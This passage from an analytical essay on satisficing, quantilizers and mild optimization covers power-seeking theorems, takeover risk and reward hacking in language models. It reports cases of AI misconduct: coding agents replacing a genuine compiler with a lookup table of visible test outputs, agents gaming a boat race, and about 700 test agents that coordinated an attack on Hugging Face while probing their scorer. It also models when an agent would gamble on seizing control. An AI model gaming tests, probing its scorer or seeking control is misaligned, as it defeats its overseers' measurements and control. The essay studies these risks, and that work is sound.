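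A decision rule that chooses death regardless of its goal is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But designers want an agent that can take on different tasks, so its choices have to depend on its goal.

Turner and Tadepalli show that the result holds for all of these rules:

- taking the best option, or choosing at random among several that tie for best;
- taking the worst option;
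- choosing each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its expected utility;
- drawing k options at random and taking the best of them;
- satisficing, which they define as choosing with equal chances among all options whose expected utility reaches a threshold;
- quantilizing from a base distribution that gives every option the same probability.

A general version of the theorem covers any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. This includes the rule of accepting only options whose expected utility equals a given target, so aiming for a fixed value does not by itself avoid the result.

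### A satisficer with three outcomes

Suppose an AI can shut down, stay on and work in the office, or stay on and work in the warehouse, and only one of these outcomes is good enough. A satisficer shuts down if that outcome is shutting down and stays on if it is either of the others, so it stays on in two of the three possible cases. A maximizer does the same, because the only acceptable outcome is also the best.

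With a lower threshold, more outcomes are acceptable and the satisficer picks among them at random. The table gives its chance of staying on.

| Acceptable outcomes | Shutdown is acceptable | Shutdown is not acceptable | Average over all placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Two | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| All three | 2/3 | – | 2/3 |

Lowering the threshold makes the satisficer less predictable for any one goal but doesn't change its average probability of staying on across goals. If every assignment of utilities to outcomes counts equally, the agent is equally likely to choose each outcome, so the average equals the share of outcomes that require staying on. With one way to shut down and 999 ways to stay on, the average is 99.9% for both a maximizer and a satisficer.

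This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped a threshold would make an agent indifferent to power. But a machine that ignored its goal and picked an outcome at random would also stay on 99.9% of the time. The average reflects how many outcomes there are of each kind and is almost no evidence of how the agent makes decisions.

### What the count depends on

Staying on can give an AI more options and still be the worse choice under most assignments of utility. Suppose shutting down leads to a certain outcome, while staying on gives the AI a choice between two gambles, one with a 70% chance of the office and a 30% chance of the warehouse, the other with the odds reversed. The three outcomes have utilities 10, 9 and 0 in some order. If shutting down is worth 9, the best gamble is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so a maximizer shuts down. It also shuts down if doing so is worth 10, which makes four of the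 six possible orders. The theorem does not apply here because it requires the larger set of options to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and neither gamble is a copy of a certain outcome.

Whether an agent seeks power also depends on what its goals are about. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that Turner and Tadepalli analyse, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose only one of them, climbing down a ladder, keeps the character alive. If goals assign value to where the character ends up, most of them favour climbing down, because only a living character can reach the many later screens. If they assign value to the first action, most favour one of the other four, and the character dies. Turner and Tadepalli find the second kind of retargetability less worrying but less useful, since people usually want an AI to bring about results.

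Their result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, while Taylor proposed one modelled on people. Suppose human operators in the three-outcome case would shut down 98% of the time and choose each of the other outcomes 1% of the time. By Taylor's bound, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 stays on at most 0.02/0.5 = 4% of the time, whatever its goal. The number of goals no longer matters much, because the base distribution makes shutdown likely for reasons unrelated to its utility.

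Developers could undo this protection by rerunning an agent until it does something useful. Suppose 98% of the plans in the base distribution are harmless but useless, 1.5% are safe and useful, and 0.5% are useful but involve seizing power. Someone who keeps drawing plans until a useful one appears will get a power-seeking plan a quarter of the time, even with q = 1. So power-seeking plans have to be rare among the useful plans in the base distribution, which is a stricter requirement than being rare among all plans.

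The largest gap is between possible goals and the goals that training produces. The theorem gives every rearrangement of a goal equal weight, but developers choose rewards and training data with some care. Turner and Tadepalli reply that better training methods are more retargetable. An early game-playing algorithm called DQN could not learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no change in reward would make it leave. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms will fetch whichever is worth more, a key from the first room or a sword from further away. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would likewise give a highly capable agent different internal goals, most of which would favour seeking power. That would make it easier to train a capable agent towards a bad goal, but it does not establish how often developers will do so.

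### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against drawing conclusions about catastrophe from such theorems. His paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent is likely to pursue power, and that it will pursue power so far that, if it succeeds, humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A theorem about keeping options open supports the first claim and perhaps a mild form of the second. It does not establish the third, because an AI can prefer to stay on without trying to take over the world.

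Thorstad also objects to counting states, both in that paper and in a later one, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Mathematically, agents avoid shutdown in these models because it is a single state with no way out. One could replace it with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep forever and can never affect the outside world. In the three-outcome example, replacing shutdown with eight such states makes eight of the ten outcomes harmless, so the average chance of staying active in the outside world falls from 67% to 20%. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers could easily solve the problem by making this replacement. But if a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

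A defender of the theorems can answer that people build AI systems to affect the outside world. Nearly every such goal gives all the Dreamland states equal value while distinguishing among states of the outside world, so Dreamland should count as one outcome. I find this convincing, but it relies on an assumption about which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorem was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

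Thorstad also argues that rearranged goals have no influence on an agent that doesn't have them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values would make that person a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of available actions increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit a crime. The relevant question is whether the person could easily have grown up with the swapped values, and Thorstad thinks a capable learner with reasonable training data could not easily have ended up with them.

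He is right that the number of possible bad goals does not show how likely an agent is to have one, but his confidence about training is harder to justify. He argues that language models already understand morality well, and reports that GPT-4o, asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence trying to cure cancer quickly, refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do if given the opportunity. Thorstad's 2024 paper itself distinguishes understanding what is wrong from being motivated to avoid it.

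### How much an agent would risk for power

The counting theorems ignore what an agent must give up to gain power, and a limited goal might make a difference there. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives newer theorems that help to show why. In the paper's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events and maximizes expected utility at the end. Its utility function is drawn at random, without favouring any outcome. The agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other position, and others too. Tarsney proves that the agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the range of achievable distributions in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

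Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what a random agent will prefer. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might choose between two kinds of power. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, prefers the first kind because it has an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, prefers the second because it has an expected value of 1/2 rather than 1/3. An agent with a low aspiration level is easy to please, so it mainly wants protection against a few bad outcomes.

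Near-absolute power would attract almost any maximizer, because it could then bring about whatever it liked best. But Tarsney makes an exception for agents that already expect to do very well or would have to pay a high price for power. A bounded objective can create that exception. Consider a capped agent that gets a utility of 1 if it completes its task and 0 otherwise, and has a probability s of completing it by ordinary means. It could instead try to seize control, which works with probability w and then guarantees the task. If the attempt fails, so does the task. The agent prefers to try only if

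w > s.

If ordinary means succeed with probability s = 0.99, an agent with capped utility needs more than a 99% chance of seizing control before it prefers a takeover. An agent whose utility grows with the resources it controls might get 1 by ordinary means and 1,000 from a takeover, so any chance above 0.1% is enough. A cap therefore gives an agent much less reason to gamble on a takeover. But it has no effect when the takeover is nearly certain to work, and little when ordinary means are unreliable. At s = 0.05, for example, a 6% chance of seizing control is enough.

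A satisficer that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.9 would reject any attempt to seize control if w is below 0.9. At or above that level, it has no preference between seizing control and simply doing its task.

Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open how hard it will be to give them good ones. He notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would all defer to whoever suggests a topping, each of them has complete power over the order. But one agent's power can come at another's expense when they want different things and won't defer to each other, and a limited goal does not guarantee that an agent will want what people want.

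### When a modest goal gets in people's way

A reader of the SatisfIA posts argued to Jobst Heitzig that an AI with a limited goal may still seek power. Suppose an AI wants to make a few trillion paperclips and no more. If people find out, they will try to shut it down, so the surest way to get its paperclips may be to take away their ability to interfere. The reader concluded that the problem lies in conflicting goals rather than in maximization, and that quantilizers are a dead end for the same reason.

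An agent that maximizes its chance of success, and so looks for the "surest way" to reach its goal, has a reason to resist any risk of shutdown. SatisfIA's agents aim for an average instead, so they have no need to resist when shutdown is unlikely enough that they can make up for it by planning to produce more if they are left running. Suppose the target is an average of one trillion paperclips and there is a 20% chance that people will shut the agent down before it makes any. The agent can plan to make 1.25 trillion if they don't, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. But if the chance of shutdown is 60% and its factory can make at most 2 trillion, it can average only 0.8 trillion, and it can reach its target only by making shutdown less likely.

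Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem and said his project offers one ingredient of safety, possibly a necessary one, but not a complete plan. In his view, an AI's goals come directly or indirectly from tasks that authorized people give it, so a conflict between an AI and people is ultimately a conflict among people. He thought the system should refuse to make a trillion paperclips because the task would probably interfere with what others want. For the most powerful systems, he suggested that something like a human jury approve each plan. He expected such a jury to reject almost every request to maximize something and to accept mostly tasks with a limited target, so he wants to know how an agent can carry out those tasks safely.

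This reply assumes the agent adopts the task as people meant it, which is much of what Thorstad's opponents doubt. It also works better for conflicts that people can foresee. A jury would notice a plan to disable the off switch but might approve a harmless-looking errand during which someone unexpectedly tries to stop the robot.

Heitzig accepted that the theorems apply to satisficers and quantilizers that choose at random. He doubted that they cover every rule based on expected utility, because he saw no formal proof and suspected a hidden assumption that the agent chooses uniformly from some set of plans. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* does contain a proof, but his suspicion was nearly right, because a rule that depends only on expected utility must give equal chances to two plans with the same expected utility. SatisfIA's safety criteria are meant to distinguish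 between such plans. For example, two ways of bringing home 21 apples may have the same expected total, even though one leaves the robot with far more control over its surroundings.

An agent that prefers the plan with less control therefore falls outside the theorem. Its safety depends on how well its designers can measure control. Heitzig's group has considered counting the states an agent could reach, but an exact count may be intractable in a complex world, so the agent would have to use an approximation. That approximation is a proxy for control, and the agent may treat a plan as modest because the proxy misses power the plan would give it.

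## What limited optimization does in trained models

Taylor's bound holds if the agent can sample exactly from its base distribution, and SatisfIA's planning guarantee holds if the agent's world model is correct. Trained systems only approximate these conditions, so researchers have tested whether weaker optimization still limits the damage from a flawed proxy, first in simulated games and later in language models.

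### Quantilizers in three altered games

In 2019 Carey altered three standard test environments so that the agent's proxy differed from its true performance:

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line and truly loses a point for every time step it takes. The proxy rewarded it for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling. The proxy was how far its ankle leaned forward on average.
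- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the score in the game. True performance subtracted a penalty for time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, where a player can keep it bouncing indefinitely.

Agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited all three flaws. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball.

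To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked recordings of human play by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate those recordings. Values of q ranged from 0.5 to 0.01. Each recording covered a whole episode, so the method quantilized over complete policies and avoided the problem of quantilizing many separate choices. An imitator trained on all the recordings served as a second comparison.

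The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore true of imitation only in Hopper.

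In theory, Video Pinball should have done best, because it was the only one of the three games in which hidden effects could only be bad. The data may explain why Hopper did best instead. People who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to perform better, so the proxy was a good guide among ordinary runs. Hopper also had about 3,800 recordings, compared with 901 for Mountain Car and 380 for Video Pinball. The top 1% therefore contained about 38 runs of Hopper but only four of Video Pinball, which is very little for a network to learn from. Taylor's bound doesn't account for the effect of having so little data, because it assumes that the agent already knows the base distribution.

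### How developers keep a language model near its base

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe, in which developers adjust a model so that its answers score well under a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. The reward model is the proxy, and the model before adjustment provides the base distribution.

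Developers discourage the adjusted model π from straying too far from the base model π₀ by penalizing its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over all answers y.

The ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is how many times more likely the new model is than the base model to give the answer y. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers the new model gives, and it is zero if the two models are identical. Training maximizes the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, so a larger λ keeps the new model closer to the base model.

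This problem has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, take as their starting point:

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model multiplies each answer's base weight by a number that grows exponentially with the reward.

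Best-of-N sampling is a simpler method that leaves the model unchanged. The system draws N answers from the base model, scores them, and returns the highest-scoring one.

### A limit for every answer or only on average

Best-of-N sampling has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. It can return an answer only if that answer turns up at least once among the N draws. For an answer with base probability p, the chance of this is

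1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ N·p.

Best-of-N sampling makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is under the base model. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same limit, and the same proof shows that the expected hidden harm is at most N times the base model's.

A quantilizer returns higher-scoring answers than best-of-n under the same limit. With q = 1%, its answer is at the 99.5th percentile by score on average, while the answer from best-of-100 is at about the 99th, because in 37% of cases none of its 100 draws comes from the top 1%. This agrees with Taylor's theorem that no other rule has a better guarantee.

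When rewards are unbounded, a KL penalty sets no uniform limit on e^(r/λ)/Z, the factor by which the optimal model multiplies an answer's base probability. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of one in a million and every other answer has a reward of 0. Moving all the probability to the exploit incurs a penalty of λ · log(1,000,000), or about 13.8λ. If the reward model scores the exploit above 13.8λ, the optimal model gives that answer more than half the time. At a score of 20λ, it does so 99.8% of the time.

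Fixing a maximum KL divergence, instead of charging for it, doesn't solve the problem. A model that gives the exploit 10% of the time, and otherwise answers as before, has a KL divergence of only 1.06. For comparison, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites an upper limit for best-of-N of

log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.09 for N = 7. By this measure the two are about equally far from the base model. But best-of-7 returns the exploit at most seven times in a million, while the other model returns it 100,000 times in a million. The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even if one rare answer becomes vastly more common.

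If all rewards lie between a and b, then under the penalty no answer can become more than e^((b−a)/λ) times as likely. With a range of 10 and λ = 1, that factor is about 22,000. The limit is loose, but it gives designers a reason to bound the reward.

Wahi also argues that distance from the base model alone cannot rank methods by vulnerability. A method may move the model far in directions where the scorer is accurate, or only a short way towards an exploit that was already common. In one production system Wahi describes, a prompt change raised the pass rate on one of an AI judge's checks from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Limiting the length of the edit would have helped little, because a short instruction can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

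### How much reward a given penalty allows

Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate the highest average reward that any method could reach under a KL penalty. The formula for the optimal model can be rewritten as

r(y) = λ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + λ · log Z.

The last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels when one compares the average reward of the two models. The gain is therefore

λ · [KL(π‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π)].

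Earlier work had only an upper limit that grew with the square root of the KL divergence. The researchers also rewrite the gain in a form developers can estimate from the base model's answers before any training. About a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough, though small values of λ needed more.

They compared this limit with real methods on two tasks: summarizing posts with a one-billion-parameter model and answering harmful prompts safely with a seven-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N came close to the limit for every N they tried, from 1 to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, obtained only a fraction of the possible gain at the same KL divergence. A guarantee for the optimal model may therefore describe best-of-N quite well but be much less informative about a model trained by reinforcement learning.

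These gains are in the reward the method optimizes, which is usually a proxy. If the reward model overrates an answer by n, the optimal model multiplies that answer's weight by an extra e^(n/λ). For an error of 2 points, this factor is about 7 at λ = 1, about 55 at λ = 0.5, and about 22,000 at λ = 0.2. The researchers conclude that larger errors and a weaker penalty both increase the loss in true reward. This supports the basic case for mild optimization, since the same error does far less damage to a model that stays closer to its base.

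Averaging the scores of several reward models also provably reduces the loss, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so using four times as many halves it. But the proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. If the people who supplied the ratings all preferred flattering answers, every reward model would overrate flattery and averaging would not correct the error.

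### When more samples make the answers worse

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested best-of-N with a three-billion-parameter language model on problems with known answers, so they could check whether the answer the reward model picked was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 79.3% as N increased, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512.

This is compatible with the limit of N. At N = 512, the limit would allow a fault that appears in one of every 512 base answers to become certain, and wrong answers to mathematics problems are much more common than that. The guarantee matters for rare disasters but provides practically no protection against everyday mistakes.

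Yu and colleagues reshaped the reward to make the selection pessimistic. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. On unusual answers its predictions are worse, so its error indicates how far an answer lies from those the reward model can judge reliably. The system then chooses the answer with the highest

reward − w · (prediction error),

where w sets the strength of the pessimism. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains varied reasoning tasks.

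| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with pessimism | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Pessimism alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The comparison at N = 512 is fairer, because someone without the correct answers can't tell which N is best. Pessimism removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard.

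Pessimism alone, shown in the last row, ignores the reward and picks the answer whose features are easiest to predict, which is roughly the most typical one. Surprisingly, it did better on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard than either rule that used the reward model, even though the small network had trained only on GSM8K. As with Carey's imitator, much of the benefit seems to have come from staying close to ordinary behaviour. Using the reward as well helped only on GSM8K, where accuracy at N = 512 was highest when the rule strongly favoured typical answers but still gave the reward some weight.

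### What a cap on the reward changes

A cap is a simpler way to reshape the reward. The designer picks a level c and replaces r with the smaller of r and c. With a KL penalty, the optimal model multiplies the weight of every answer that reaches the cap by the same factor, so those answers keep their base proportions. As λ approaches zero, the model gives only those answers, still in the same proportions, and so becomes a quantilizer whose q is the share of base answers that reach the cap. Without the cap, it would become a maximizer as λ approaches zero.

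The same holds for best-of-N if the system breaks ties at random. Suppose 10% of base answers reach the cap and one in a million is an exploit with the highest raw score. Best-of-a-million returns the exploit 63% of the time without the cap, but only about one time in 100,000 with it. Drawing more samples doesn't raise the chance when the cap is in place.

This protection works only if plenty of sound answers reach the cap and something breaks ties in favour of ordinary answers. If no sound answers reach the cap, the capped reward is the same as the original one, and the system maximizes it. Without a KL penalty to break ties, reinforcement learning could settle on any answer that reaches the cap, including the exploit. Even with a penalty, PPO and GRPO ended up far from the optimum in experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, so they may not preserve the base proportions.

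A cap also does nothing to prevent exploits that are common among the answers that reach it. Many language models already train on capped rewards, such as one point for a correct final answer and none for a wrong one. Wang and colleagues point out that checking only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning.

### Coding agents and a score that stops at 100%

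An automated test suite is a bounded objective, since no program can pass more than all of its tests. It is also a proxy for what the user wants. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features. A hidden suite tested whether those features worked together, as the written specification required. *SpecBench* calls the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

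The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but large gaps remained. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length, though length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21). More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

A search for the highest score can throw away honest work. In one case, an agent had to write a compiler for the C programming language. It wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for each visible test program and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the genuine compiler because the table scored higher.

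If Simon's searcher had an aspiration level of 50% of the visible tests, it would have stopped at the genuine compiler or sooner. At 90%, it would have rejected that compiler and could have accepted the table. A threshold would have prevented the exploit here only if it was low enough to accept a compiler that failed nearly half its visible tests.

Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the gaps between visible and hidden test scores arose because agents built features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Such failures may reflect lack of skill as much as excessive optimization, and stronger models did have smaller gaps. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened the gap on the compiler task by 25 points. The results are good evidence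 that extra optimization does not repair a flawed proxy, but weaker evidence that it generally makes matters worse.

Training on the proxy gives a more direct test of optimization pressure. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small grid-based games into text. The agent receives a visible reward, the proxy, while a hidden reward measures what the designers want. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow tile to collect points instead of completing laps, without any training on the game. Training models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward widened the gap between the two rewards. According to their analysis, the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly and stuck to it before they discovered the safe one.

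Adjusting a bonus for randomness in the models' actions did not solve the problem. That result is not evidence against quantilizers, because such a bonus pulls an agent towards choosing all actions equally often, not towards a trusted source of actions.

The tests also show that an agent can appear restrained by mistake. In a game that measures whether an agent resists being switched off, one model got a nearly perfect hidden score because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

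### Maximizing one criterion and satisficing on the rest

Some developers use thresholds for only part of the goal. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, to reach a set level on average. It also penalizes KL divergence from the base model. The method runs while the model generates text, so it needs no retraining, and a user can change the levels.

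SITAlign chooses an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. Sample several likely next tokens from the base model.
2. For each token, estimate how the finished answer would score on every criterion.
3. Give each secondary criterion a weight, which is zero if its threshold is met with room to spare.
4. Choose a token at random, with probability proportional to its base probability times the exponential of its weighted total score.

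The case for a threshold rests on a small experiment. The researchers scored answers from a seven-billion-parameter model with a harmlessness reward model, whose scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless. A developer could therefore require a score of at least −12 and optimize for helpfulness within that limit. On one safety dataset, SITAlign beat an earlier method that used a fixed weighted sum by 22.3% in how often GPT-4 judged its answers at least as helpful.

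The method is useful, but it offers little protection against a flawed measure of helpfulness, because it still maximizes that measure subject to the KL penalty. The −12 threshold applies to an average, so a system could meet it with two thirds of its answers at 0 and one third at −36. The 90% figure comes from answers that nobody had selected for helpfulness, whereas a system that searches for the most helpful answers above −12 may favour those whose harmfulness the reward model fails to detect.

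### Holding a quantity at a target

None of these experiments gives a model a goal for which more is worse. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, tests whether the runaway maximization familiar from reinforcement learning also occurs in language models. The tests draw on biology and economics. One kind concerns homeostasis, in which a quantity such as body temperature has a target and both too much and too little are bad. Others require the model to use a resource sustainably, balance several goals, or account for diminishing returns. The model repeatedly reads a few numbers as text and chooses an action, with no map to navigate and little else to distract it.

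*BioBlue* (2025), the paper on these benchmarks, reports that the models appear at first to respect limits and balance their objectives. Over long interactions, especially those with several objectives, they gradually shift towards maximizing a single quantity without limit. Once this happens, a model usually doesn't recover. A short test would miss these failures because they appear only after a while.

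This is the most direct evidence on whether language models can pursue a bounded goal, and it is discouraging for anyone who plans simply to describe one in a prompt. It doesn't establish that the models contain a hidden maximizer. A language model continues the text it is given, which after many turns consists largely of its own earlier actions, so a model that copied the recent pattern could drift in the same way without preferring more of anything. The result also doesn't test SatisfIA's approach, because SatisfIA's algorithm recalculates its target after every step, whereas a language model has only the instruction.

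Giving an agent a task with a clear end point does not guarantee that it will limit the means it uses, either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examines an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on computer security tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a short string of data as proof, and then had nothing further to achieve. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that they seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the scorer worked. The incident does not show that the agents were maximizers, because an agent that needed only a passing score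 would have had the same reason to investigate the scorer. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each was simply maximizing its own score.

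## How losses change what people accept

Simon expected people who find no acceptable option to lower their aspiration level, look for new options, or do both. He did not treat losses as a special case. But someone who is content with a profit of €5 may refuse a loss of €5 even when they have no better option. If people regularly do this, their standards don't simply adjust to the available options, and satisficing works differently when all the options are bad.

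### Reference points and framing

Economists usually apply expected utility theory to total wealth. In this theory, someone with €1,000 who bets €100 compares having €900 with having €1,100. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) object that people seldom think of small amounts this way. In prospect theory, which they introduced in 1979, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above a reference point (a gain) or below it (a loss). The reference point is usually what the person already has, but it can move. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, give the example of an employee who expects a bonus of €100, gets €10, and sees it as a loss of €90.

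With the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a change of x is worth

v(x) = x^0.88 if x ≥ 0, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 if x < 0.

A gain of €100 has a value of 58 units, and a loss of €100 has a value of −129. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The exponent below 1 represents diminishing sensitivity: going from a loss of €10 to one of €20 hurts more than going from a loss of €110 to one of €120. Diminishing sensitivity helps explain why people often gamble to escape a certain loss. In one of the 1979 problems, 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000.

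Rewording a choice can move the reference point and so change what people choose, which is called the framing effect. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain programme. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, most people chose the gamble.

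A reference point differs from an aspiration level. A salesperson who starts the day with nothing may count every sale as a gain and still refuse to go home with less than €200. The reference point and the aspiration level coincide only if people find any gain acceptable and any loss unacceptable. Prospect theory doesn't predict this. Its value function bends at zero but doesn't jump, so replacing a loss of one cent with a gain of one cent barely changes an option's value.

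Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, looked for such a jump with pairs of lotteries like these, in which all four outcomes are equally likely:

- −€45, +€0.50, +€1 and +€52;
- −€40, −€1, −€0.50 and +€56.

The second lottery pays €3.63 on average and the first only €2.13, and prospect theory with the usual estimates also favours the second. But the second loses money 75% of the time and the first only 25%. In tasks where people chose between lotteries, divided money among them or decided how much to invest, they tended to favour the ones that lost less often. Zeisberger therefore adopts a formula that adds two terms to the usual sum:

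V = Σ pᵢ · v(xᵢ) + μ⁺ · P(any gain) − μ⁻ · P(any loss).

If μ⁻ is larger than μ⁺, people dislike losing, whatever the amount. This is how an aspiration level of zero would appear in a value function. *Loss avoidance during social interactions* reports a similar pattern from seven experiments with games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants consistently tried to avoid ending with a loss, even when that meant a loss for the other player, but the experiments produced as much evidence against loss aversion as for it. A 2015 experiment by Enrico Diecidue and colleagues, which Zeisberger cites, didn't support a jump. It found no special aversion to the probability of losing when participants put a price on each lottery.

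### Higher standards when outcomes look like losses

Schneider (1992), in *Framing and Conflict*, used aspiration levels to explain a framing result that fits poorly with prospect theory. She gave college students risky choices with positive or negative wording. Their preferences were strong and mostly cautious when the wording was positive. With negative wording, prospect theory predicts a fairly steady preference for the gamble, but there was seldom a clear majority for either option, and the same student often chose differently when the problem came up again.

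According to Schneider, people set a higher standard for an acceptable outcome when they see a loss than when they see a gain. In the disease problem, someone who reads about lives saved might consider 200 survivors a success, while someone who reads about deaths might accept only very few. For the second person, 400 certain deaths are unacceptable, but the gamble will probably have an unacceptable result too, so the standard gives no clear reason to choose either option.

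This reverses the adjustment that Simon described, in which the level falls when good options are scarce. But Schneider inferred the levels from the choices they were meant to explain. Even without an aspiration level, people might waver because they find the two options about equally attractive. Her idea does fit with *Between Hope and Fear*, in which Lopes had already proposed the aspiration level as a second factor in risky choice, alongside people's wish for security or for a chance at a large gain.

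### Two decks of cards

*To not settle for small losses* (Pang, Blanco and colleagues, 2016) tested more directly how people respond when every option seems to fall below zero. Psychology students, who took part for course credit, repeatedly chose between two decks of cards and won or lost points each time. They were told to gain as many points and lose as few as possible, but not how the payoffs worked.

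The "decreasing" deck always paid more at once, but choosing it lowered later payoffs from both decks. The "increasing" deck paid less at once and raised later payoffs. Let h be the number of times a participant chose the increasing deck in the last ten trials. In Experiment 1 the payoffs were:

| Condition | Decreasing deck | Increasing deck |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | 5 + 5h | −35 + 5h |
| Losses | −5 + 5h | −45 + 5h |

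The researchers made the losses condition by subtracting 10 points from every payoff, so the difference between the decks was the same in both conditions. Choosing the increasing deck gave 40 fewer points than the decreasing deck on that trial but added 5 points to each of the next ten payoffs, for a net gain of 10. Someone who always chose the increasing deck would end up with 15 points per trial in the gains condition and 5 in the losses condition, compared with 5 and −5 for someone who always chose the decreasing deck.

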